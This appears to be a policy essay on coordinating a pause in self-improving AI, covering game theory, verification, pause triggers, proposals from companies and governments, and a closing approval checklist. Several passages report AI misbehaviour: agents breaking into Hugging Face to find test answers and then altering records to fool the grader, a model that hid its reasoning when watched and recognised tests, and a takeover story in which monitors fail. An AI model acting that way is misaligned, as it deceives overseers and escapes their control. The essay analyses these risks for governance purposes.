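Yudkowsky and Soares take the opposite view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They hold that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whoever built it and however good their intentions. In their takeover story, which Conitzer discusses, an AI's thoughts drift into something like a different language, and guardrails designed to detect dangerous thoughts stop working. On this view, *r* is enormous and a single process is enough to cause the disaster,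 so a ban on building such AI has to cover everyone.

The evidence on trained models does not support that much certainty, since current systems mostly behave well and some good training generalises widely. But even a small chance of catastrophe can be reason enough not to proceed. If a catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as the benefit is good, a 2 per cent chance of one already makes *r* equal to 2.

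Irving wants to slow down immediately, and said in an August interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that a careful analysis would probably find that the right time to do so has already passed. Irving thinks it would be hard for one company to slow down alone, but that agreement among fewer than ten people could be enough. According to Reed, the interviewer, these are the heads of the AI companies, the leaders of a couple of countries and perhaps some people in China. Irving also works on what to do if the slowdown doesn't happen, as a co-author of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues on making automated safety research more reliable.

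Paul Christiano's position is similar. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Christiano would probably slow down now, until companies and governments have the security and risk management to slow down sharply later. Christiano also leads a research centre working on a theoretical approach to alignment in case today's methods fail completely. Preparing a fallback makes sense whichever estimate of the risk is right, because the people who want to wait may not get their way.

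Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argued that a pause by one company would change who was in the lead but achieve much less than a joint pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, points out that in February the company had dropped a stronger promise, which was never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone".

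A conditional offer to stop suits a coordination game, where each party is willing to stop if the other does. It is not enough in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each party would gain by secretly continuing while the other stops. The offer's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the parties can check that everyone has stopped.

### What a verifiable pause needs

Under *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal, all frontier developers would stop certain kinds of research if evaluators found sufficiently dangerous capabilities in a model. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favours a different trigger, a limit on the risk itself as judged by outside assessors, and gives the example of a 1 per cent existential risk per month. That limit is generous, since a company just within it would run a risk of about 11 per cent over a year and 21 per cent over two. Assessors would also need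 a credible way to estimate such figures, which does not yet exist.

A simpler rule would impose a fixed delay. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model is allowed to help build its successor. If the wait applied to every generation, there could be at most about four to six generations a year. This rule wouldn't require anyone to estimate a probability, but 90 days may not be long enough to find a fault.

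The rule also has to specify which work must stop. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), written by an OpenAI employee in a personal capacity, supports laws that keep people in practical control of how AI systems build their successors. It opposes broad limits on using AI to improve AI, a long-standing practice. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest that companies that cross a threshold should move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. Companies would probably accept this more readily than a halt, but it would be harder to police because the same staff and machines would keep working on other projects.

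**Detection.** Anthropic notes that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, that it uses general-purpose equipment, and that whoever cheated could take the lead. The world has verified difficult agreements before, such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but the methods and trust took decades to build. Inspectors of an AI pause would need to know where the chips in a data centre were and what they were doing. AI Futures Project adds that auditors would have to distinguish the use of AI to automate AI research from other uses.

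Even imperfect detection can persuade a party to refrain. In the coordination game with *r* at 1.5, a party that thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to proceed will proceed too. If inspections would prevent half of those cases, the likelihood falls to 30 per cent, and refraining becomes the better choice.

**A pause needs a condition for lifting it.** Without one, it ends when the company runs out of money or patience. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 because its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was so good at hacking. Astra could recognise a test about half the time, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that the testers told OpenAI they could not establish whether the model was safe, and that the company released it anyway.

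A pause with a fixed end date gives everyone certainty, but it may end before the safety work is finished. If the pause instead lasts until someone achieves a required result, it might never end. One compromise is to set a review date in advance and let work resume only if named tests have produced named results.

**An adjudicator** has to rule on whether the trigger, a breach or the end condition has occurred. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-wide standards body that would test models before release. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that it could eventually coordinate a slowdown. A body that depends on the companies for money or access will find it hard to rule against them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, one of its outside evaluators, $1 billion over five years.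 Countries that distrust each other would also need a body that none of them controls.

### The call to slow down

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. They were looking for the test's answers, and afterwards altered records of their activities to deceive the automatic grader. On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) cited this incident and the recent acceleration of AI research as reasons to slow down. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

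Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, then coordinating limits on progress among democratic countries, and finally seeking agreement with authoritarian ones. He did not ask companies to stop training models. He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. By 2026, he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, provided researchers used it to work on alignment.

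Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* reports that more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies have signed an open letter, published before Amodei's essay, asking the government to support international work on the tools needed for pacing. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all supported Amodei's call, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk, however, thought that research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would do little about recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the companies before any release.

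David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, asked why companies that wanted to slow down needed the government to make them. Conitzer's game only partly supports his objection. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a company can sincerely want a rule for everyone and still lose by stopping alone. But if a company believes that its own process does the company more harm than good whatever its rivals do, Sacks is right and it should stop without waiting for a law. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, objected that a few dominant firms would write the rules for everyone else, and called them a cartel. His objection is a good reason not to let the companies choose the adjudicator, but it does not show that the danger is small.

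The two most powerful governments were hostile. Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

Amodei (2026) has since made the proposal more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, which outlines legislation that would include a speed limit on self-improvement. He also welcomes a White House agreement with China on a hotline for reporting incidents. Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

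Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would want a pause if every relevant party joined, which Amodei's essay leaves unclear. The answer matters because Anthropic's offer in June depended on that condition. Mowshowitz also finds that the evaluators have not received the full employee-like access the companies promised.

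Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill in Congress to ban superintelligent AI outright. Even a milder law would be hard to pass over a presidential veto, because an override takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects the Democrats to hold 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats after the November elections, so at least 11 Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans would have to join them.

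### The Manchester Compact

Britain is seeking an international agreement on AI. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a point where it could improve itself without human direction. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims for a "Manchester Compact" among the G20: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public good.

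Burnham was relying on a letter from the AI Security Institute. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the letter as finding "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

The four aims would help with detection, and the institute is due to publish draft technical standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. But the proposal so far has no trigger for stopping anything and no adjudicator. It is also slow. The summit that would adopt it is set for 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, and Burnham conceded that the world could not wait until then to act. American support is also doubtful. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president,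 according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

### Questions to settle before approval

Whoever has the authority to approve a self-improving process, in a company or a government, should refuse until they have written answers to these questions:

1. What exactly would the approval allow? It should state how many generations may run, with how much computing power, which decisions stay with people, and when the approval expires.
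2. What kind of outcome do the safeguards assume? If they assume an AI that people can still understand, the answer should name an early sign that this is no longer true.
3. How likely is a catastrophe, and who says so? At least one estimate should come from people who gain nothing if the process goes ahead, and the strongest dissent should be attached.
4. What would six more months of research change? If the safety team can name an experiment that might reverse the decision, it should run that experiment first.
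5. Would going ahead still be right if every rival stopped? If it would not, the next step is to ask the rivals what evidence would persuade them to stop.
6. Who would bear the risk without sharing in the benefits, and who speaks for them in the decision?
7. Which observation would end the run, who would give the order, and what would it cost that person to give it?
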